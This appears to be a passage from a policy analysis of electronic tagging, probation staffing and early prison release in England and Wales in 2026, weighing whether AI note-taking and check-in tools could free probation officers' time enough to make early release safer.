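The National Audit Office was most concerned about people who should have been wearing a tag but were not. In March 2026, official records showed 28,700 people with tags and about 8,900 more who had an active order but no tag. Those 8,900 were 24% of everyone with an order, above the 15% that HMPPS is prepared to tolerate. Some of them were old cases that nobody had closed, but the 28,700 included people whose tags had been disconnected for at least two weeks. The true number without monitoring could therefore be higher or lower than 8,900.

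HMPPS told the auditors that it checks serious further offences for links to tagging failures and had not found an increase. This is somewhat reassuring, but would be more so if HMPPS knew who was unmonitored and for how long.

A joint inspection of probation and the police found similar problems three months later. The Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice*, published on 29 October 2026, covers bail and community sentences as well as release on licence. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late* (2026), inspectors examined 180 cases and judged that only 55% of GPS and radio frequency tags had been fitted promptly. About one person in five waited more than two weeks. In nearly one case in ten, nobody had assigned any equipment even five months after monitoring should have begun.

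With a random sample of 180, the 55% could be off by about seven percentage points either way. The longest delays must have begun before October, so the inspection does not test the progression model. But delays like these would matter more under the new rules, because the default tags are short. If the end date stays fixed, a two-week delay would use up nearly two-fifths of the 36-day default tag on an 18-month sentence, and a five-month delay would be longer than the whole default tag on a six-year sentence.

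The delays affect victims and the people awaiting tags. A woman named Michelle told the Guardian that her former partner, who had punched her and threatened her with a knife, left prison on 15 October without the GPS tag she had been promised he would wear. She and her four children had moved into a static caravan. EconoTimes reported that inspectors found people waiting for a tag may have to stay at home for long periods.

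### How an alert reaches a probation officer

When a tag raises an alert, Serco's staff review it and decide whether it is a possible breach. If it is, they notify probation for people on licence, or the police for people on court bail. Serco then sends a "breach pack" of documents with the evidence an official needs to decide what to do.

The contract groups breaches into 24-hour periods that start at 07:00. Serco has until 10:00 on the morning a period ends to send the first notice, and until noon the next day to send the pack. The pack is therefore due 29 to 53 hours after the breach, depending on when in the period the breach happened. Serco is often faster, and in February 2026 it took 20 hours on average. It must respond more quickly in especially dangerous cases, of which there are fewer than 100.

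Some officials told the National Audit Office that they had expected an immediate response to breaches. Nobody has set a general time limit for the probation officer's decision. The national guidance only requires an administrator to prompt the officer if no outcome has been recorded after five days.

### A curfew breach on a Tuesday night

Suppose a man on licence from an 18-month sentence has a radio frequency tag and must be at home from 19:00 to 07:00. On Tuesday he goes out at 23:20 and comes back at 01:40.

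| When | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Prison staff send Serco his address and curfew hours | Someone enters the wrong hours, so the software raises false alerts or misses real breaches |
| Tuesday, 23:20 | The unit in his home loses the signal and the software raises an alert | A technical fault produces the same alert |
| Overnight | Serco's staff review the alert | They take a real absence for a fault, or a fault for an absence |
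| Wednesday, by 10:00 | Serco notifies probation | The officer is busy with appointments |
| Wednesday, about 19:20 | The breach pack arrives, if it takes the average 20 hours | The office has closed for the day |
| Thursday | The officer reads the pack and contacts him | The pack is long and hard to interpret, or the officer has no time to read it |
| The following week | An administrator asks for an outcome if the officer has not recorded one | He may have gone out again in the meantime |

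The man could have spent those two hours and 20 minutes at a hospital with his daughter or outside his former partner's house. The tag would raise the same alert either way, because it detects only that he was not at home. The officer has to find out where he went, perhaps by asking for proof from the hospital or checking whether the former partner has called the police.

The officer can talk to him about keeping the curfew, change its terms, formally warn him or start a recall. If he was at the hospital and the officer does not believe him, he could spend 56 days in prison for looking after his daughter. If he was outside the house and the officer accepts a false story, his former partner remains in danger. A GPS tag would have shown where he went, but the contract would still have allowed the pack to arrive on Thursday.

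The police have a smaller part in a case like this, because they usually become involved only to arrest him if probation recalls him. But they too are short of staff. Black Country Radio's *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches* reports that the Metropolitan Police is cutting back on enforcement because of pressure on resources. The cutback is likely to matter most for people on bail, whose breaches go straight to the police.

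### Too many alerts and too few recorded outcomes

A review for the ministry estimated that tags produce between 530,000 and three million alerts a year, or roughly 1,500 to 8,000 a day. Software errors cause 3% to 10% of them. Serco's staff must look at every alert, but only 10% to 50% lead to a breach pack. Such wide ranges suggest that the ministry knows little about its own system.

Officials record an outcome for only 200 to 270 of every 1,000 breach packs, and nearly half of those outcomes are "no further action". For the rest, there is no record of whether anyone acted.

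A record of "no further action" can mean that the alert was false, the person had a good excuse, or the officer had no time to pursue it. In "Alert Reviewed. No Action", published in the December 2026 issue of the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly*, Stephanie Fleming and Janna Broaddus argue that records should explain the reasoning behind a decision as well as its outcome. For example, a note that the officer had seen a hospital letter would help a colleague dealing with a second late-night absence a week later.

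HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a short guide for officers, tells them to check that the right equipment is in place and covers every condition, and to ask whether the data supports or contradicts what the person has told them.

The National Audit Office (NAO) recommends that HMPPS consider handling alerts according to risk. NAO staff visiting a police force saw officers treat long gaps in the monitoring of high-risk offenders much like short gaps with technical causes. Simple rules could do much of the sorting without AI, for example by putting a breach of a victim's exclusion zone ahead of a ten-minute curfew breach.

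An AI system would also need reliable examples to learn from, and the current records would be poor ones. Most have no recorded outcome, and a model trained on the rest could learn to dismiss the kinds of alert that busy officers had ignored. HMPPS would need to record outcomes and reasons properly before it could train or test such a system.

### Online Check-ins

Online Check-ins lets people on probation report remotely. It launched nationally in April 2026 alongside three other digital services, including Justice Transcribe. The UK government's roadmap says the four have had strong uptake, no reported incidents and early signs of reducing administrative work. It gives no separate results for Online Check-ins, so any reduction could come mostly from the other three.

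AI has a clearer role in remote check-ins than in tagging. Ministers announced a pilot of these check-ins in the summer of 2025. They said that people would record short videos of themselves on a phone and answer questions about their recent behaviour. AI would confirm their identity, and probation would receive an alert if the match failed or an answer was worrying.

Face-matching software generally converts an image of a face into a set of numbers, compares them with those from a stored photograph, and accepts the match if the two sets are close enough. A strict threshold will reject some people checking in as themselves, perhaps because of bad lighting or a new beard, while a loose one makes it easier for somebody else to check in for them. If the software wrongly rejected 1% of 10,000 check-ins, staff would have to handle 100 false alerts without treating those people as if they had missed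 an appointment.

Even a correct match proves only who is in the video. The man in the example could pass the identity check and then give a false answer about where he was on Tuesday night. A short video, like the audio recording of a meeting, can also miss signs that an officer in the same room would notice.

A remote check-in is better suited to someone at low risk with a settled home and job, who mainly needs to confirm that nothing has changed. It would be a poor substitute for a meeting with a man who has a history of domestic abuse, because the officer needs to ask follow-up questions and judge the answers. It could still be useful as extra contact between his appointments.

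Experts at a government roundtable took a similar view of such tools in general. The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026) reports good evidence that apps, chatbots and online platforms can help people take responsibility for themselves or tackle addiction. The tools help when they support a personal relationship with probation staff rather than replace it.

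### Tools in use and tools still planned

HMPPS is working on several other monitoring tools. The National Audit Office described their progress as follows.

| Tool | What it does | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crime mapping | Compares the movements of tagged burglars, thieves and robbers with the locations of crimes | In use in 19 police force areas, with national rollout planned from September 2027 |
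| Tagging before release | Fits the tag in prison instead of at home | Piloted in six prisons, with national rollout delayed from September 2026 to January 2027 |
| EM Data Insights | Gives probation officers quick access to tag data | Pilot due in June 2026, with national rollout planned for the autumn |
| E-surveillance | Warns wearers that they are in breach so that they can correct it | Prototype, with no rollout date |
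| Proximity monitoring | Raises an alert if a tagged offender comes too close to a device carried by the victim | Pilot in early development, with no rollout date |

None of these tools necessarily requires AI. Proximity monitoring, which Spain, Italy and Australia already use, needs only the locations of two devices and a rule about the distance between them. But it needs a much faster response than the present system provides. If a violent man is 200 metres from his victim, a breach pack sent the next evening is too late. The police would have to receive the alert at once and have someone available to send.

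E-surveillance could reduce the number of alerts staff have to deal with. A message at 19:05 might prompt someone who had lost track of time to go home, although it would do little to stop a person who meant to break the curfew.

The Government Office for Science notes give general advice from a roundtable held in October 2024, two years before publication, and are not government policy. Participants thought officials should decide what they want to achieve before choosing a technology. They found mixed evidence that tags and data-based risk assessments change offenders' behaviour, and thought the setting in which staff use a tool matters more than its technical abilities. They pointed to Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands, which make limited use of technology, mainly to support trained staff.

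### Whether tags reduce reoffending

There is some evidence that tags work while people are wearing them. Among people serving sentences in the community, Ministry of Justice evaluations published in 2025 linked radio frequency tags to a fall in reoffending of about eight percentage points for suspended sentences and 11 for community orders. GPS tags were associated with a fall in reoffending of around seven points for some crimes, such as theft and robbery. Crime mapping also prevented an estimated 16,000 unnecessary arrests, because the police could see that a suspect had been somewhere else.

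An interim study of alcohol tags for prison leavers, by contrast, found no statistically significant effect on recalls.

The radio frequency results may not carry over to early release. They come from people who were not leaving prison, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the tag from that of the curfew. The people with tags may also have differed from the comparison group in ways the data did not show. The evaluations also do not establish whether any benefit lasts after the tag comes off, which matters because the default tag may last only 36 days.

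The government is expanding tagging. In September 2025 the Ministry of Justice estimated that its reforms could put up to 22,000 more people a year on tags from 2027, about 13,000 of them prison leavers. It has set aside up to £175 million over three years. The number of people on tags at any one time will rise by less, because many will wear them only briefly. If 13,000 prison leavers a year each wore a tag for 73 days, about 2,600 would have one on an average day, but Serco would still have to fit and remove 13,000 tags a year.

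A House of Lords committee cited a projection of about 48,000 people on tags and warned that the expansion could fail without urgent reforms, better evidence and more investment in probation. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Probation “being set up to fail” by government electronic monitoring plans* reports that the committee wrote to two ministers. One was Alex Norris, then at the Home Office and now Justice Secretary.

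Clinks accepts that tags can help to manage risk, but warns that they may give "a false sense of assurance" if probation lacks the staff to act on breaches quickly and consistently. It adds that tags do not address the causes of offending, such as addiction, debt or unstable housing.

In response to the joint inspection, the ministry said in a statement to the Guardian that it was putting more people on tags and attaching more of the devices in prison, ahead of release. Serco's reply was that it tries to tag everyone who should be tagged and lets the authorities know when a visit fails. Fitting tags in prison should prevent many of the delays the inspectors found, because the person is certain to be there, but it will not help officers who have no time to read breach packs. The national rollout is not due to start until January 2027, after the first four rounds of releases under the progression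 model.

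## Whether saved staff time makes early release safer

An officer who spends less time writing notes has more time to read breach packs, visit people at home and find out why someone missed an appointment. Since AI does not choose who leaves prison, this is the most plausible way for it to make early release safer. The argument has five premises:

1. Early release gives probation staff more supervision to do.
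2. AI saves those staff time.
3. They spend the time on supervision.
4. More or better supervision reduces reoffending.
5. The reduction is large enough to matter.

AI makes the releases safer only if the last four points are all true. The first point affects what the saved time achieves, because supervision will be no better than before if that time only makes up for new work.

### How much work early release adds

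People who leave prison sooner start supervision sooner, but most do not stay under it for longer. On an 18-month sentence under the 40% rule, the licence began 7.2 months into the sentence and ended at 18 months. From April 2024, under a policy called Reset, probation generally stopped seeing people in the last third of the licence, so supervision lasted 7.2 months. Under the progression model, it lasts six months.

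The National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (October 2025) reports that HMPPS expected the unsupervised final stage to offset the effect of the earlier release point, but expected tagging to create extra work. Early estimates were that 8,000 to 14,000 more people would be tagged. The Sentencing Act also steers courts towards suspending short prison sentences, which puts more offenders under supervision in the community. HMPPS estimated that together these measures would require 1,250 more full-time posts by 2027–28, while other policy changes would save 750.

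The first premise is therefore true of the Act as a whole, but early release may account for only a small part of the extra work. Early release mainly changes when the work has to be done. About 700 people left prison on 1 October 2026, and most of them would otherwise have left over the following five weeks. Probation has to complete a sentence plan within 15 working days of a person's first appointment, so the plans for this group all fell due at about the same time.

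### The shortage of probation officers

In March 2025 probation supervised 241,540 people, 166,853 of them in the community. Later totals are not comparable, because statisticians changed how they count the caseload from January 2026, as *OMSQ Q1 2026* explains.

The service had too few qualified officers before the new release rules began, and the shortage has grown. The table combines the audit's figures with newer ones from HM Prison and Probation Service (2026).

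| Qualified probation officers (full-time equivalent) | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In post | 5,636 | 5,445 |
| Target | 7,115 | 7,380 |
| Shortfall | 1,479 | 1,935 |
| Share of target filled | 79% | 74% |

Probation staff numbers rose by 1,310 in the year to June 2026, but more than half of the increase was in probation services officers, who handle low- and medium-risk cases. Only qualified officers can take high-risk cases, which grew from 12% of the community caseload in June 2021 to 22% in December 2024. Another 2,099 full-time equivalent staff were in training in June 2026. Qualifying can take 27 months, so someone who started in October 2026 may not finish until early 2029, long after the last round of releases.

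Even the staffing targets are probably too low. When HMPPS re-timed the tasks of supervising people, it found that it had needed about 15,700 staff for this work in 2024. Its target had been 10,300, and it had 8,300 in post. Even after recruitment and cuts to some supervision, it forecast a gap of 3,150 out of about 15,000 posts for 2026–27.

That forecast also assumes staff can work faster than they say they do. Officers reported that a first risk assessment and sentence plan took 7.2 hours on average, but HMPPS allowed six because it thought training would speed officers up. Using the times staff reported would add roughly 1,500 posts to the gap.

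The shortage affects the supervision people receive. In an average month of 2024–25, 46 of the 108 local probation units were not doing all the supervision that national rules require. Eighteen of those were providing only basic supervision to protect the public.

### Where the saved time goes

The second premise, that AI saves time, is plausible but has not been measured. The ministry's forecast that the note-taking tool will save 450,000 hours a year relies on an assumed saving per meeting. The ministry has also published no evidence of how officers use any time they save.

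HMPPS has already counted on much of this time to reduce its staffing gap. Its planned digital and process changes, which include the AI note-taking tool, were meant to free up the equivalent of 1,700 posts. Even after counting those savings and allowing for the Sentencing Act, HMPPS expected to be about 1,950 posts short in 2027–28. The saved hours are therefore part of a plan to cope with a shortage, and officers will not have them as spare time.

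HMPPS has also considered reducing the number of contacts officers have with each person, which it thought might save another 1,000 posts. The new supervision tiers also cap contacts, so a person on licence could see an officer less often even though AI is saving that officer time.

Some evidence suggests that managers can direct saved time to the highest-risk people. After Reset cut contact with lower-risk people, officers had around 15% to 20% more contact with those at very high risk of causing serious harm. But qualified officers told the auditors that Reset had barely reduced their workloads, because they still had to deal with breaches by people they no longer saw. HMPPS has not evaluated Reset's effect on reoffending or public safety.

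Other work could easily absorb the forecast saving of about one working week per officer per year. HMPPS estimated that a practitioner would need a week just to read the guidance for the roughly 100 process changes proposed in 2023–24. Average sickness absence also rose from 8.9 to 13.2 days a year between March 2021 and March 2025, an increase nearly as large as the time the tool is supposed to save per person.

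Some officers will use the time to go home earlier, which could also help if it persuades them to stay in the job. The proportion of probation staff leaving fell from 9.3% in the year to March 2025 to 8.3% in the year to June 2026. With about 22,000 staff, a fall of one percentage point means about 220 fewer people leaving a year. The tool reached all officers only in early 2026, so it cannot explain much of that fall, but even a small effect on retention could be worth almost as much as the hours saved, partly because experienced staff are particularly hard to replace.

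### What supervision does to reoffending

The auditors cite 2023 research by HM Inspectorate of Probation indicating that high-quality supervision significantly reduced reoffending and helped more people complete their sentences. They do not give the size of the effect. Such studies also have to account for the possibility that people who turn up and cooperate, and so are easier to supervise well, might have reoffended less anyway.

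National trends are weaker evidence. Among adults who left custody or started a court order, the reoffending rate rose from 31% for the April to June 2021 group to 36% for the July to September 2023 group. Inspectors found that the quality of supervision had fallen. But the pandemic had lowered the earlier rate, and housing, poverty and police activity also affect reoffending. The auditors concluded that probation's effect on reoffending cannot be measured directly.

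The 2023 research is about the quality of supervision, and extra time improves quality only if officers use it well. In 2024 inspectors judged that officers had adequately assessed the risk of harm in 28% of cases, compared with 60% in 2018–19. The inspection method changed between those dates, so the figures are only roughly comparable. In more recent work on public protection, HM Inspectorate of Probation found that officers had done nothing to address the risk in almost two-thirds of cases.

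More time would solve some of these problems. In the North West, HM Inspectorate of Probation found that officers did too little analysis and did not contact other agencies enough to get a full picture of the person. With more time, officers could ring the police or children's services. But inspectors also found that officers lacked "professional curiosity", meaning that they did not question what people told them. The inspectors blamed inexperience as well as high caseloads. By March 2025, 38% of qualified officers had four years' service or less. Even with more time, new officers may not know which answers to question.

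The charity Nacro and its network of people who have been through the justice system interviewed 74 people for *A Probation Service fit for the future* (2026). Nacro concluded from the interviews that rehabilitation suffers when managing risk takes precedence over it. Ray Priestley, a retired probation officer writing in the Probation Institute's journal, describes how bureaucracy and rising workloads weakened the relationships central to the job over 25 years. If Nacro and Priestley are right, officers would do more good by using the saved time to help someone find housing than by carrying out another check.

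### Whether closer supervision means more recalls

An officer who sees someone more often is also more likely to notice a breach. Closer supervision could therefore send more people back to prison, even if their behaviour does not change.

In a statement that Hewson published for the Prison Reform Trust, the charity's chief executive, Pia Sinha, said the new licence conditions risked "putting a rocket booster under the record high recall population" and adding to the pressure on probation. In March 2025 recalled prisoners made up 15% of the prison population, and their number had risen by 49% since June 2021.

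In *Recall to prison should protect the public, not punish instability*, the former Lord Chancellor Falconer (2026) put the number at over 12,000 in October 2026. He wrote that only 22% of recalled people had committed a further offence, and that many of the others had broken their conditions while dealing with homelessness, addiction or poor mental health. Some of the other 78% may still have been dangerous, because probation can recall someone whose risk has risen even if they haven't committed another crime.

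Saved time could help staff avoid some recalls. Suppose a man leaves his approved address because other residents are using drugs and he is trying to stay clean. An officer under pressure may start a recall because there is no time to look for another room. Falconer also wants an early review of every recall. Probation can already release someone before the end of the 56 days if it judges this safe and submits a report, but staff need time to write the report.

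Fewer recalls would also free cells. If recalls continued at the late-2025 rate of 14,349 a quarter and each lasted 56 days, recalled prisoners would fill about 8,700 places at any one time. Avoiding one recall in ten would free about 870 places, roughly half the number empty just before the new scheme began. Preventing recalls may be the most valuable use of officers' time. But the ministry would have to track reoffending as well as recalls, because an officer can also avoid a recall by ignoring a real danger.

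### How far 450,000 hours would go

A saving of 450,000 staff hours a year comes to about 1.9 hours for each of the 241,540 people probation supervises, or nine minutes a month. It comes to 2.7 hours a year for each person if the count includes only those in the community.

The man serving 18 months would have 13 meetings if he saw his officer every two weeks during his six months of supervision. If the tool saved 10 minutes each time, his officer would gain a little over two hours. HMPPS allows six hours for his risk assessment, but it takes 7.2, so the extra 1.2 hours could use more than half of the time saved. That would be a good use of it, given how many assessments inspectors found inadequate, but it would leave less than an hour for anything else.

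At 1,600 working hours per post, 450,000 hours is equivalent to about 280 full-time staff.

| Compared with | Full-time posts | 280 posts as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast gap in supervision staff, 2026–27 | 3,150 | 9% |
| Shortage of qualified officers, June 2026 | 1,935 | 14% |
| Growth in all probation staff, year to June 2026 | 1,310 | 21% |
| Possible saving from fewer contacts | 1,000 | 28% |

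If the tool saves five minutes per meeting instead of 10, each of these shares halves. Ordinary recruitment added more than four times as many posts in one year as the tool is forecast to save. Managers also cannot deploy the saved time as they could 280 new staff, because it comes in short pieces spread across thousands of officers in different places.

Officers could spend more of the saved time with each person if they concentrated it on the most dangerous people. At the end of 2024, 36,413 people in the community were at high or very high risk of causing serious harm. Dividing 450,000 hours among them would give each about 12 hours a year, enough for an extra hour-long meeting every month. Officers with mostly lower-risk cases would have to take over some of their colleagues' work to make this possible.

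### Extra time at liberty and the danger of full prisons

Even with better supervision, people released early may burgle a house or turn up at a former partner's door, which they could not do from a cell. By the time the first prisoners left, almost every group connected with criminal justice had given warnings, Ronald (2026) reported for CNN in *Britain's prisons are full. The solution has sparked outrage*. Victims' groups questioned whether the authorities could monitor the people they were releasing, according to IBTimes UK's *England and Wales Release Around 700 Prisoners Early* (2026).

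If each of the expected 4,500 people leaves 36 days early, and 36% of them reoffend at an even rate over a year, roughly 160 people (3.6%) would reoffend during the extra 36 days. The true number could well be higher, because the 4,500 includes only people who leave on the first day of each round, and those with longer sentences leave more than 36 days early.

To offset the 160 additional reoffenders, better supervision would have to lower the reoffending rate among the 166,853 people supervised in the community by about a tenth of a percentage point. That is a small reduction, so the fifth premise is more plausible than it seems from the staffing figures. Even if supervision achieved it, the victims of those 160 people would still have been harmed.

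But the ministry could not confirm such a small effect. A trial would need about 37,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a fall from 36% to 35%. Detecting a fall of 0.1 percentage points would take millions of people, far more than probation supervises. The ministry would do better to measure things that change more visibly, such as how quickly officers respond to breaches or how many risk assessments inspectors find adequate.

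In *The government must focus on public protection when it comes to prison releases*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Rowland argues that early releases are generally safer than having no cells for people who are committing crimes now. She writes that barges and army barracks could not provide enough places, and that little suggests longer sentences make people less likely to reoffend after release.

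This is a strong case for releasing some prisoners early if prisons would otherwise have filled up, as both ministers and the Institute expected. It does not show that probation can manage the people who leave. Rowland thinks good supervision protects the public more than longer custody does, but says the service is not providing it. Inspectors rated two-thirds of the local units they visited in 2024 and 2025 inadequate in every area of service delivery. Rowland wants more resources for probation and proper domestic abuse checks before anyone goes home on a curfew. AI could make a difference on this part of the dispute, because officers could use the time it saves to do those checks.

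### Workload, pay and industrial action

Probation staff object mainly to the amount of work. In August 2026 the general secretary of Napo, the probation officers' union, said that ministers needed to recognise how much early release depended on probation staff, according to Civil Service World's *Probation Service crisis is ‘worse than prisons’, union warns* (2026). Days later, 90.7% of votes in an informal Napo ballot supported strike action over workloads. Dunton (2026) reported in *Probation officers vote in favour of strike action* that the union would not give the turnout but said a "significant majority" had voted.

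Formal ballots on pay and workloads followed. *Confidence Broken*, the campaign page of the union Napo, gives 23 November as the start of industrial action. Ministers defended the pay offer that the union had rejected (Jones, 2026, *Ministers defend pay offer for probation workers amid strike threat*).

AI could ease the workload dispute a little. It currently summarises about four meetings per officer per week, so saving 10 minutes on each would free about 40 minutes. That would not bring officers back to a normal week. In July 2025 the average workload of qualified officers was above what HMPPS considers full capacity in 10 of the 12 regions, even though its measure still relied on old task times that were too short. The tool also does not settle the pay dispute, since staff who handle more cases with its help may reasonably ask for a share of the benefit.

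A strike could also use up the saved time quickly. If 6,000 officers walked out for one day, probation would lose about 44,000 hours, a tenth of what the tool is forecast to save in a year.

### Objections about punishment

The opposition's complaint that early release leaves criminals laughing at victims is partly about punishment. A victim may think six months in prison is too little for a crime that a judge thought deserved 18 months. That objection would stand even if the offender never broke the law again, so it doesn't depend on how many hours probation saves or how well officers use them.

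Rowland partly concedes the point. She argues that in 2020 and 2022 governments lengthened the time serious offenders spend in prison without enough cells to hold them, and so made promises to victims that they could not keep. She would put safeguarding ahead of punishment now that places are short. Someone who believes that a sentence should mean what the judge said could accept her account of how the shortage arose and still think the new release point unjust.

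The late exclusions show how the two aims can conflict. Ministers chose them by offence, so an offender probation considers low risk can be excluded while a higher-risk offender leaves after a third of the sentence. Sinha called the exclusions politically understandable, but warned in the statement Hewson published that they had reduced the number of prison places the Act would free and made a return to emergency releases more likely. Emergency releases would give probation less time to prepare.
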